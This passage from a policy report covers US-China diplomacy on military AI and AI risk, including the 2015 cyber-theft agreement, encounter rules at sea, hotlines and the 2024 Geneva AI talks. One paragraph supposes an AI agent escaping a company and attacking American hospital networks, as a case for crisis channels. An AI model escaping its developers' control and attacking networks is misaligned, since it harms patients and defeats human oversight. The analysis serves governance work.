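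The PLA may have objected to the more detailed texts because they came closer to covering its own weapons. The Foreign Ministry had its own reasons to refuse, since it prefers UN talks to meetings that American allies organise. China has not explained who made the decisions in Seoul and A Coruña, so its refusals do not prove that the PLA has a veto.

The State Council Information Office, rather than the army or the Foreign Ministry, published China's latest arms-control white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It discusses AI alongside outer space and cyberspace, in a chapter on international security in new fields. In a paper for the UN weapons talks the same month, China (2025) said that military AI should help maintain peace, comply with international law and minimise harm to civilians. A white paper carries more authority inside China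 than an ambassador's speech because it states the position of the whole government. The PLA presumably saw the white paper before publication.

In June 2026 the disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, described the military use of AI as an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Sun Xiaobo summarized China's policy for the United Nations in October. His principles were human control, responsible use, different rules for different systems, and consultation open to all countries, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). He also accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority". Neither account names a PLA officer, but diplomats may not have written these positions alone, because the military's cooperation office has arms-control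 staff who could have commented on the drafts.

The UN talks could soon require something more specific. An expert group adopted its report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. In November, states agreed to further talks aimed at regulating these weapons by 2028, but left open whether the rules would be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) also blamed Russia and the United States, and did not describe China's part in the final bargaining.

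Their resistance has spared China a difficult choice. If the talks produce a binding agreement, Chinese diplomats will have to decide whether conditions are finally "mature", and the PLA will have to say which of its weapons the agreement would cover. The Equipment Development Department would then need to turn "human control" into design requirements, including what a drone must do when it loses contact with its operator.

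## How earlier agreements on cyber theft and encounters at sea fared

China and the United States have already made agreements about conduct that some of the Chinese negotiators could not control. Hackers, many of them soldiers, had to stop taking trade secrets from American companies, and ship captains and pilots had to stop coming dangerously close to each other. In both cases, outsiders could partly measure what happened afterwards.

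### A working group without the hackers

When the US secretary of state, John Kerry, visited Beijing in April 2013, the two governments agreed to set up a working group on cyber security. Two diplomats, Christopher Painter of the State Department and Dai Bing of the Foreign Ministry, led the group, which first met in Washington that July.

The main American complaint was about the PLA. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, had traced years of thefts from companies to the PLA's Unit 61398. FireEye told the USCC (2015), a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that the unit belonged to the Third Department of the General Staff. No diplomat could give the unit orders. A spokesman for Dai's own Foreign Ministry had also dismissed Mandiant's findings as unfounded (quoted in FireEye's *Redline Drawn*, 2016), so Dai could hardly negotiate an end to the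 thefts.

On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five PLA officers with breaking into the networks of American nuclear, metals and solar companies and a trade union. The United States had never charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. China suspended the working group within a day.

The PLA may have pressed for the suspension, but the leadership could equally have wanted to retaliate and picked the most obvious meeting to cancel. For more than a year afterwards, the two governments had no regular channel for discussing the subject.

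### Meng Jianzhu goes to Washington

In April 2015, President Barack Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on foreign hackers. By the end of August, newspapers were reporting that his officials had begun to prepare sanctions against Chinese individuals and companies. Xi was due in Washington for a state visit in late September.

Two weeks before the visit, Xi sent Meng Jianzhu as his special envoy. Meng was a Politburo member and headed the Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, which oversees the police, the courts and the Ministry of State Security. According to the American Presidency Project's *Readout of Senior Administration Officials' Meeting* (2015), the secretary of homeland security, Jeh Johnson, hosted Meng for talks between 9 and 12 September and brought the Chinese delegation together with officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, the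 FBI and the intelligence agencies. Meng also met the FBI's director and the national security adviser, Susan Rice.

Meng was a much stronger counterpart than Dai. He could speak for the police and state security, and his Politburo seat put him far above a Foreign Ministry official. But his commission had no authority over the PLA. He could make commitments about what the army would do only as the envoy of Xi, who chaired the CMC.

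China admitted nothing in public. According to The Diplomat (2015), the Foreign Ministry said Meng had called for more trust and cooperation on cyber security during the trip. A Xinhua report in China Daily, *China, US reach important consensus on cyber security* (2015), described the result as a consensus on fighting cyber crime, which made the two governments sound like partners against criminals.

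On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. Chen and Lim (2015) pointed out in *Xi Jinping's Economic Cybersecurity Agreement with Barack Obama* that this was the first time the two governments had agreed on this. The two governments also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and to set up two high-level groups and a hotline, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

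The presidents made a political promise rather than signing a treaty. The promise ruled out only theft for commercial advantage, so spying on a government or its weapons remained acceptable. If a hacker copied the plans of a navigation system, the Americans would have to know who used them afterwards to tell whether China had broken its promise.

Police and security ministries ran most of the follow-up. Johnson and the US attorney general led the American side, and Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, led the Chinese side. The Chinese participants named in advance came from the Ministry of Public Security, the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Justice and the CAC. The Foreign Ministry had a smaller role, in a group of experts that discussed rules for state behaviour online. The Ministry of National Defence was not listed for the main dialogue, although the only Chinese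 officials the United States had charged with commercial hacking were PLA officers.

The dialogue held its second round in June 2016. An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that China sent senior leaders even after Johnson pulled out because of a mass shooting in Orlando. The official said the Obama administration was still assessing whether China was complying.

### What FireEye measured

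FireEye published the best-known evidence that month. Its analysts reviewed nearly three and a half years of activity, starting in early 2013, by 72 groups they suspected of being based in China or serving Chinese state interests. They counted 262 compromises, defined as a group entering a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were in American organisations' networks and 80 were in 25 other countries.

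FireEye's researchers recorded more than 70 intrusions by Chinese groups in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). They had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but between September 2015 and June 2016 they saw only 13 break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the drop at 90% in two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

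However, FireEye found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. A further drop came just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity.

FireEye's data came mainly from its own customers' networks, so a group that moved to other targets could have seemed to stop. The blog emptywheel (2016) objected that FireEye had not shown where the decline took place, and that the numbers might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. Late discoveries would affect the last few months of data most, because victims often take months to notice an intruder. The objection is much weaker for the drop in 2014, which came two years before FireEye published.

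Intrusions are also an imperfect measure of whether China kept its promise. Some groups still active in 2016 had set up hidden access to a network but, as far as FireEye could see, had not taken anything. Others had collected files on navigation or on technology used in American military projects, which could have helped the PLA, a Chinese company or both.

### Why the intrusions fell

The timing rules out some explanations for the start of the decline, but not for what kept the numbers low.

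| Possible cause | Date | Fit with a fall that began in mid-2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's campaign against corruption, including private use of state resources | From late 2012 | Could have reduced unauthorised hacking gradually |
| Public exposure of Unit 61398 | February 2013 | Intrusions were still numerous 14 months later |
| US charges against PLA officers | May 2014 | Came just before the fall |
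| Sanctions order and threats | April to September 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but could explain the drop before Xi's visit |
| Agreement between Obama and Xi | September 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but could have prolonged it |
| PLA reorganisation that put cyber units under a new Strategic Support Force | December 2015 | Too late to start the fall, but could have prolonged it |

FireEye concluded that the agreement was one of a longer series of changes. Kevin Mandia, who had just become its chief executive, told Reuters that several of these changes had contributed to the decline. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security division until October 2016, emphasized the charges against the five officers when he discussed the decline, according to MIT Technology Review. He had overseen that case and so had an interest in its success, but the timing supports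 his account.

Some PLA soldiers probably hacked companies for private profit, and a commander who wanted disciplined cyber units would have stopped them even if Washington had never complained. The fall in hacking could therefore have been a by-product of the PLA reform, through which Xi sought to control the army.

FireEye did not see many groups change their behaviour at about the same time, as they probably would have after a single order from Beijing. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped breaking into American organisations to spy on them but still used their servers to attack targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all 72 groups equally, since they included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals as well as officials.

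The agreement therefore deserves at most some credit. It may have kept intrusions low for a year or two, and it gave the United States an agreed standard to cite later, which the country had lacked in 2013.

### The Ministry of State Security takes over

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of its 2015 agreement, although the number of attacks had fallen sharply after the agreement. By then American prosecutors were mostly charging people connected with the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018 they accused two men of working with the ministry's Tianjin bureau to steal data from at least 45 technology companies and from firms that manage other companies' computer systems. In 2021 they charged three officers of the ministry's Hainan department over a campaign that lasted until 2018.

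Any shift of this work from the PLA to the ministry was only partial. Prosecutors also charged officers of the ministry's Jiangsu department over thefts of jet-engine designs that had started in 2010, five years before the agreement. In 2020 they charged four PLA members with the 2017 theft of personal data and trade secrets from Equifax, an American credit agency. Charges cover only what investigators detected and chose to make public, but together they suggest that the PLA did less commercial hacking after 2015 and that the ministry did a larger share of what remained.

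Whether an agency took part in the talks evidently mattered less than whether China's leadership wanted the cyber thefts to stop and was prepared to punish those who continued. The PLA was absent, but its commercial hacking seems to have fallen. People working with the Ministry of State Security went on stealing, even though the ministry was on the list for the dialogue and reported to a commission whose head had negotiated the consensus. These cases count against the simplest theory about Chinese counterparts, that a promise fails when the body responsible is missing from the talks.

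### Rules for ships and aircraft

The Chinese signatories of agreements on military encounters had more authority. Defence Minister Chi Haotian, who was also a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement with the US defence secretary, William Cohen, in Beijing in January 1998.

The agreement set up yearly meetings and working groups at which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. It did not set a minimum distance between fighters and other aircraft or create an emergency line. These gaps soon mattered when, on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese military airfield without permission, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

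The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers, but for hours he could not get anyone to answer his calls. The Foreign Ministry then handled the negotiations. It had to rely on the PLA for an account of the collision, and the PLA had a strong incentive to blame the American crew. China released the crew after Prueher delivered a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing. Officers did not meet under the 1998 agreement to discuss the accident until September, five months later.

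In 2014 the two defence ministries added two memoranda. One covers advance notice of major military activities. The other sets rules for encounters, such as keeping a safe distance, making radio contact and not aiming weapons at the other side. These rules applied at first to ships, and a September 2015 annex extended them to aircraft in flight. Chang Wanquan, the minister who signed for China, was also a CMC member.

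The rules did not prevent dangerous flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. After Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, American commanders reported far fewer. The rules had not changed, so the improvement probably came from new instructions to Chinese pilots. The earlier intercepts were therefore more likely a policy, or at least something senior officers tolerated, than a sign that the PLA could not control its pilots.

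Whether the meetings take place depends on US-China relations. China cancelled them, along with other talks, in August 2022 and agreed at Woodside to resume them. In November 2026 officers met in Shanghai for three days to review the year's encounters under the 2014 rules and choose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese navy, whose ships have to follow the rules, published its own account of the meeting, so it was directly involved.

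### Who answers the phone

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defence chiefs in 2008. On both, one side requests a call and the other decides whether and when to take it. Kurt Campbell, Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in May 2021 that when the Americans had used a hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

That same month the two sides were arguing about whom the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, should call. The Pentagon had asked for Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the CMC, but China offered the defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The Americans reasoned that Austin was directly below the president in the chain of command and that Xu held the closest equivalent position in China. Chinese state media accused them of ignoring the protocol that ministers talk to ministers. Wei was an ordinary member of the CMC, but as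 minister he did not command troops.

Both arguments were reasonable, because no Chinese official has the same job as an American defence secretary. But China could have let Austin speak to both men, so its insistence on protocol also spared Xu an unwelcome conversation. Austin eventually gave way and spoke to Wei in April 2022.

Having an agreed counterpart did not help much in the next crisis. On 4 February 2023, right after an American fighter shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Austin and Wei, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions, refused to hold talks with Austin in Singapore that June. Austin did not speak to a Chinese defence minister again until 16 April 2024. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening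 of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes that conversation as one of several contacts aimed at improving relations.

By then the counterpart was Dong Jun, because China had removed Li. Courts have since given both Wei and Li suspended death sentences, according to Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026). A channel that depended on a particular Chinese minister could therefore have failed even if relations had been good.

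A more useful contact followed in September 2024, when Admiral Samuel Paparo, head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, held a video call with General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command. It was the first such call between the two commands. Wu's forces operated in the South China Sea, so he could have told them directly to keep their distance. But the Eastern Theatre Command covers the waters around Taiwan, and no similar call with its commander is publicly known. Two months later Dong declined to meet Austin, which Robertson described as the talks' first breakdown in a year.

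### The crisis memorandum of 2026

The most recent attempt came out of the Washington summit of September 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced in a one-page statement that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described the statement as light on details. In its list of the summit's results, Xinhua said only that the two militaries would conclude the memorandum "as soon as possible".

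The militaries do not appear to have signed it by early December 2026. Their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed more channels for managing crises and faster ways to communicate, and the Pentagon said that discussions would continue, according to Newsroom America. On 13 November, a reporter asked China's defence ministry about rumours that the US defence secretary and the Pacific commander would soon visit. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, neither confirmed the visits nor mentioned a signing, according to Xinhua's bilingual transcript.

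Two days later the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides were still preparing the document and hoped to agree on it before the presidents met in Shenzhen. It attributed the slow progress to disagreement inside the US administration. If that is right, the division of authority in Beijing was not the main obstacle this time.

No published account names the people the memorandum would connect. Past disputes make the choice of people the memorandum's most important detail, and each likely option has a drawback.

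| Chinese counterpart | American counterpart | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence minister | Defence secretary | China accepts this pairing | The minister commands no troops and has no CMC seat |
| CMC vice-chairman | Defence secretary | Commands forces under Xi | China refused this pairing in 2021 |
| Chief of the Joint Staff Department | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Close to operations | China expelled the last known holder of the post in September 2026 |
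| Theatre commander | Head of the Indo-Pacific Command | Controls the ships and aircraft involved | The Americans would need a separate link to each Chinese theatre |
| CMC's international cooperation office | Pentagon policy officials | They already meet regularly | The office can only pass messages on |

Dong Jun could probably sign for his ministry, as Chi and Chang did. But unlike them, he does not sit on the CMC. The CMC would have to issue its own instruction to the troops, which the Americans might never see. A memorandum that named several posts, with a duty officer for each, would be more likely to survive a purge or a dispute over protocol.

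### What carries over to AI

The lesson about leaders seems to apply best to AI. Intrusions dipped before Xi's state visit and dangerous intercepts declined after Woodside, although nobody had negotiated new rules for pilots. So if Xi tells the PLA to keep humans in charge of an AI system, his instruction will probably have some effect even if no general attended the talks. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported an understanding of this kind on 20 November. It was announced by the US Treasury secretary, who has no military command. The effect may fade when relations worsen, as it did with the promise on hacking.

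The problems with hotlines also apply to AI. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese company on a Saturday night and starts breaking into American hospital networks. The planned channel for AI incidents would be little use if the Chinese official on duty had to ask a minister for permission to answer, or if Beijing had suspended contacts over Taiwan. The two governments would need to decide beforehand who answers and what that person may disclose without further approval. They would also have to agree to keep the line open during political disputes, which China has been unwilling to do with its military channels.

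Compliance with an AI agreement would be harder to check than compliance with the agreements on cyber theft and encounters at sea. The United States could gather evidence for those without Chinese permission, because American companies found Chinese hackers in their own networks and American pilots could film a fighter that came too close. A Chinese company that skips a safety test leaves no such evidence abroad, and neither does a PLA unit that lets software choose its targets during an exercise. The main exception is an AI agent that attacks a foreign network. The victim can collect evidence, as FireEye did, though it might be hard to prove whether the agent escaped or somebody sent it.

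The United States would also have different leverage. In 2015 it wanted China to stop commercial cyber theft, which it said its own agencies did not engage in, and it could threaten particular companies and officers. Both countries are now building frontier models and military AI, and China would expect the United States to accept any limit it proposed for China. An agreement would therefore be harder to impose, but China would have more reason to keep it because it would get something in return.

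The Ministry of State Security carries out a growing share of China's hacking, so a promise needs to cover more than the military. If China agreed only that the PLA would not use AI agents to attack American power grids, the ministry or a contractor could still do so. The 2015 text avoided part of this problem by covering the whole government and anyone it knowingly supported. A promise on AI would need to be at least as broad, and only Xi could make it for the army, the ministries and the Party together.

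## The Geneva talks of May 2024

Chinese and American government experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the talks that Biden and Xi had agreed on six months earlier. China's Foreign Ministry called it the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, but the two governments never held another while Biden was president.

American officials have since blamed the disappointing result partly on China's choice of delegates. That choice probably did affect the conversation, but it cannot explain the lack of an agreement, because the Americans had announced beforehand that they were not seeking one.

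### Six months of preparation

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he believed Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were convinced of the need for cooperation and had authorised the talks (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). But he thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

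In March 2024 the two countries co-sponsored a UN resolution on responsible AI development, as Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) noted. In April US Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing and agreed with Wang that the AI talks would go ahead. In early May US arms-control official Paul Dean publicly invited China and Russia to match the US commitment to total human control over nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*.

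China and the United States agreed to use the Geneva talks to discuss their concerns and explain how they handled AI at home, with an emphasis on the safety of advanced systems, according to *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024). The White House described the scope in similar terms before the talks. A senior American official told reporters that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables" and that their results would influence later rounds. The official declined to comment when asked whether the two sides might promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, Radio Free Asia reported.

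American officials also stressed that their own policies were not up for negotiation, according to TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024), a Reuters report. This ruled out negotiating over American export controls, which seem to have mattered most to China. But the United States planned to complain about the Chinese military's use of AI.

Beijing hoped to gain insight and influence through international discussions and to present itself as a responsible power, according to Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment (South China Morning Post, 2024). It could do both by attending the talks, without signing anything. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that the Chinese delegates also wanted the United States to relax its limits on technology exports and proposed considering joint AI research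 projects.

### The two delegations

The official statements name only three people, one Chinese and two American, and otherwise give ministries and departments. The list the White House published after the meeting matches the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yang Tao, director-general for North American and Oceanian affairs at the Foreign Ministry | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology at the State Department |
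| Foreign policy and security | Foreign Ministry; office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | National Security Council; State Department |
| Technology and the economy | MOST, NDRC, CAC and MIIT | Commerce Department |
| Armed forces | None | None |

The Chinese delegation was broader than reporters had expected. Just before the meeting, Reuters and the South China Morning Post mentioned only the Foreign Ministry and the NDRC. China may have added the other four bodies late, or the early reports may have been incomplete.

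China named only Yang, so we can't tell how much expertise the others brought. The CAC could have sent an engineer who assesses chatbots or a diplomat from its international office. The American list has the same problem. The Commerce Department administered the chip controls and housed the new US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, so its officials could have come to discuss either.

Neither the Chinese nor the American list included the military, but its absence probably mattered more on the Chinese side. Chhabra worked on the president's staff, which coordinates policy across the government, including the Pentagon, while Yang's ministry had no comparable connection to the PLA.

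MOFCOM, China's trade negotiator, did not attend either. The Chinese delegates could protest American chip controls, but without it they were not well prepared to bargain over the details.

### The two readouts compared

On 15 May, the two governments published separate accounts of the meeting. The Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) led with each side's complaint about the other. The full government accounts differ on several other points.

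| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The two sides exchanged views on AI safety and managing risk. AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy | Both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks. AI should be beneficial, safe and fair |
| Misuse | The United States raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" (China) | Not mentioned |
| Export restrictions | Not mentioned | China took a stern position on American "restrictions and pressure" |
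| United Nations | Not mentioned, though the United States wanted to keep building a global consensus | The UN should take the leading role. China would work with other countries, including the United States, on global rules and standards |
| Development | AI should help developed and developing countries | Both sides described how they use AI to support their economies and societies |
| Next steps | The two sides need to keep lines of communication open | Both sides will carry out the presidents' consensus from San Francisco |

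The two sides agreed on very little about risk beyond the point that AI has dangers as well as benefits, which almost any government could accept. Neither side's account of the talks defines an advanced system, gives an example of a dangerous capability or mentions a test that both countries might use.

The complaint about misuse is vague too. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reports that Adrienne Watson, a National Security Council spokesperson, did not explain which concerns the Americans had raised. The best clue is the briefing before the talks, where the senior official said that China was deploying AI in civilian, military and national security sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. If Chhabra and Center repeated this in Geneva, they were criticising China's armed forces and security services to ministries that ran neither.

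On exports, the Chinese wording was stronger than the English translation suggests. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "restrictions and pressure", but Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) translates its last word, *daya*, as "suppression". The timing also made the argument worse, because Reuters had reported earlier that month that the Biden administration was considering new limits on China's access to the most advanced American AI models. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the Global Times that plans like this showed American hardliners would not change their attitude.

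The disagreement about the United Nations was partly about who would write the rules. According to China-US Focus, China favoured the UN partly to keep American companies or the American government from dominating the rules, and partly to appeal to developing countries. The United States cooperated in UN bodies but gave more attention to the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. A more technical Chinese delegation would not have resolved this difference.

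Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that during the talks China had rejected limits on AI in its nuclear forces, and attributed this to Chhabra. But in the remarks it quotes, he only describes the American position and says that all countries should adopt it. The Chinese delegates may have refused outright or had no instructions to discuss the subject. Six months later in Lima, Xi accepted a statement on human control of nuclear decisions, so any refusal in Geneva was not final.

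### What participants said later

Most of what outsiders know about the meeting comes from Americans. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large US delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not give the four attendees' names or nationalities, but they described the meeting from the American side.

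The Americans' "high hopes" seem at odds with the official statement that the United States expected no deliverables. Both could be true if they wanted a serious discussion of the technical risks but did not expect an agreement.

Rush Doshi, a former White House official, said that Beijing had limited what the talks could achieve by sending its Foreign Ministry instead of a technical agency, according to *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. This is wrong if he meant that only the Foreign Ministry attended, since both governments' lists of attendees included four bodies with responsibilities for technology. He may have meant that diplomats controlled the discussion, which is more plausible because Yang was the only Chinese chair. The Decoder says Doshi led the negotiations, but the official statements give that role to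 Chhabra and Center. Doshi may have been more involved in the preparations.

*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a similar account, in which the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, organises unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, but he does not say that he was in Geneva.

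Sullivan was more positive. He wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting had no significant results, but that the two sides did identify "critical areas of risk that required further work", which he did not list. Sullivan had helped to create the channel and was arguing for more talks, so he had reason to emphasise what it had achieved. The four participants could likewise have preferred to blame the other side for a disappointing day.

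No published account records whether the officials from MOST, the NDRC, the CAC and MIIT spoke, let alone whether they could answer questions about their own fields. According to the Chinese readout, both sides presented their governance measures, so somebody presumably explained rules such as the CAC's filing system. The CAC's representative could have done that easily, but would have found it much harder to say whether a Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the filing system did not test for that.

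Several American officials have described Chinese delegates changing the subject. Chinese participants have not given a comparable account, and nobody has published the Chinese view of what the Americans refused to discuss. The scholars whom the Global Times interviewed had not taken part in the talks, and they blamed the United States. Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, said that Washington tended to use AI as a weapon to keep its advantage.

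### Did the delegation shape the result?

Some evidence supports the complaint that China sent the wrong people. In November 2023, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister from MOST, represented China at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, where China joined the United States and other countries in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Six months later, at the Geneva talks, a delegation under the Foreign Ministry reportedly treated similar risks as theoretical. A chair from MOST might have been more receptive.

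Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, also doubts that Chinese experts are as unconcerned as their government has suggested. In 2026 he told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and "sometimes they say what they think". If so, the Americans might have had a better discussion with engineers than with diplomats. But most of his examples are about how far Chinese companies had fallen behind rather than how they judged the dangers.

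A different delegation would probably have raised export controls too. MIIT, the NDRC and MOST all had programmes that depended on advanced chips, so they had more to gain from weaker controls than the diplomats did. If one of them had led the delegation, the protest might have been more detailed.

The Americans would not bargain over the controls with anyone. In June 2024 Chhabra said that the Geneva channel was "not a venue for us in any way to negotiate our technology protection measures". Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease its controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024. Even a Chinese vice-premier could not have made that trade, because the United States was unwilling to make it.

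The leadership's view of the risks may explain both the choice of delegates and their behavior. Sullivan said that China was less focused than the United States on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The Chinese therefore saw warnings about loss of control as "a bit abstract" and of little relevance to how China was using AI. A government that holds this view has little reason to send its best model testers. China also had fewer of them in 2024. Since then, Singer notes, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that a co-founder of Anthropic found similar to his own company's.

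By July 2026 China was asking for technical engagement instead of political talks, and was expected to spend a month deciding which ministries to send, according to Quartz (2026). The same ministries existed in 2024, but the technology and the leadership's interest in it had changed. This suggests that the 2024 delegation reflected a political choice more than a permanent weakness of the Chinese system.

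Distrust would also have limited any delegation. Sullivan said that the Chinese naturally view an American proposal to restrict some capability "as being a trap". They had particular reason to be suspicious in Geneva, because the United States was warning them about advanced AI while trying to deny them the chips to build it. American officials were suspicious too, and their readout accused China of misusing AI.

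The coming US election is a weaker explanation. It was less than six months away, and Chinese officials could not know whether the next president would honour anything they agreed with Biden's team. But Xi accepted the Lima statement on nuclear weapons after Donald Trump had won, when Biden had only two months left in office. Uncertainty about the election might have discouraged China from making demanding promises, but it did not rule out a simple one.

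That statement is also evidence against the view that the delegation determined the result. It concerned nuclear weapons, the field in which the Geneva delegation was least able to speak for China, yet it was the only agreement on AI risk that the two governments reached under Biden. Sullivan wrote that it took more than a year to negotiate, so the work must have started before Geneva. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats the statement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. Given Sullivan's timeline, the meeting more likely helped a negotiation already under way.

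Former negotiators seem to think the choice of topic matters a great deal. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel had seven former US officials with experience of official dialogues with China rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was tiny, and Kimmel, a former diplomat, drew it from his own contacts. Still, the ratings fit what happened in 2024, when a narrow nuclear promise succeeded and a broad exchange about advanced AI did not.

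The limited American mandate is enough to explain why the Geneva talks produced no agreement. Chip controls and China's low concern about extreme risks probably hurt the quality of the discussion more than the choice of officials did. Better experts might have made the meeting more technical. They could also have given the Americans an early idea of which Chinese bodies could test a model, which would have been useful even without an agreement.

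### Why no second round followed

Both governments remained open to further talks after Geneva. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said on 6 June that the United States wanted to continue, and suggested that the two sides could compare how they align frontier systems with human values, according to China-US Focus. Chhabra said on 24 June that he hoped the channel would stay open. Later rounds might include more senior officials and even defence departments, according to the same China-US Focus analysis.

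China seemed willing as well. When Sullivan visited Beijing in late August, the Chinese summary of his talks with Wang Yi included plans for a call between military commanders and, at an appropriate time, a second round of the AI dialogue. The commanders spoke two weeks later, but the AI officials did not meet again.

Neither government has published a reason for the lack of a second meeting. Concordia AI's newsletter records a two-year gap in formal talks on AI risk but does not explain it. Sullivan said that after the election he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they favoured a much more hands-off approach to AI and did not seem particularly interested. This helps explain why there were no talks in 2025, but not why the Biden administration could not arrange another meeting in the eight months it had left after Geneva.

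The dispute over arms sales to Taiwan may have slowed preparations for a second round of AI talks without formally stopping them. China suspended arms-control talks in July because of the sales, and Kimmel includes disputes of this kind among the usual reasons why US-China dialogues collapse. But the Foreign Ministry's announcement concerned arms control, and a month later China still planned to hold a second AI round.

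American chip policy probably made another meeting less attractive to China. The Chinese delegates had asked in Geneva for relief from the chip controls, and Chhabra then said publicly that the channel could never provide it. They could expect more questions about runaway AI and misuse at a second round, and nothing in return. No Chinese official is known to have given this reason, and the controls did not prevent the Lima statement, so it remains an inference.

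The simplest explanation may be that neither side considered a second round urgent enough to fit into a crowded autumn. Sullivan thought Chinese leaders saw AI diplomacy as a long-term process, in which they would lose little by waiting a few months for a new president. His own government was meanwhile negotiating the nuclear statement. A presidential statement was a clearer achievement for an outgoing administration than another exchange of views between directors-general, and it depended more on Xi's approval than on the ministries that had travelled to Geneva. Kimmel refers to a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, so some officials may have kept talking about AI in a narrower setting.

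## What the two leaders have agreed on AI

Biden telephoned Xi in September 2021 because, American officials said, lower-ranking Chinese officials had been unwilling to hold substantive talks and only Xi himself could. The record on AI seems to support this view. The two countries' delegations left Geneva without an agreement in May 2024, but six months later, in Lima, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

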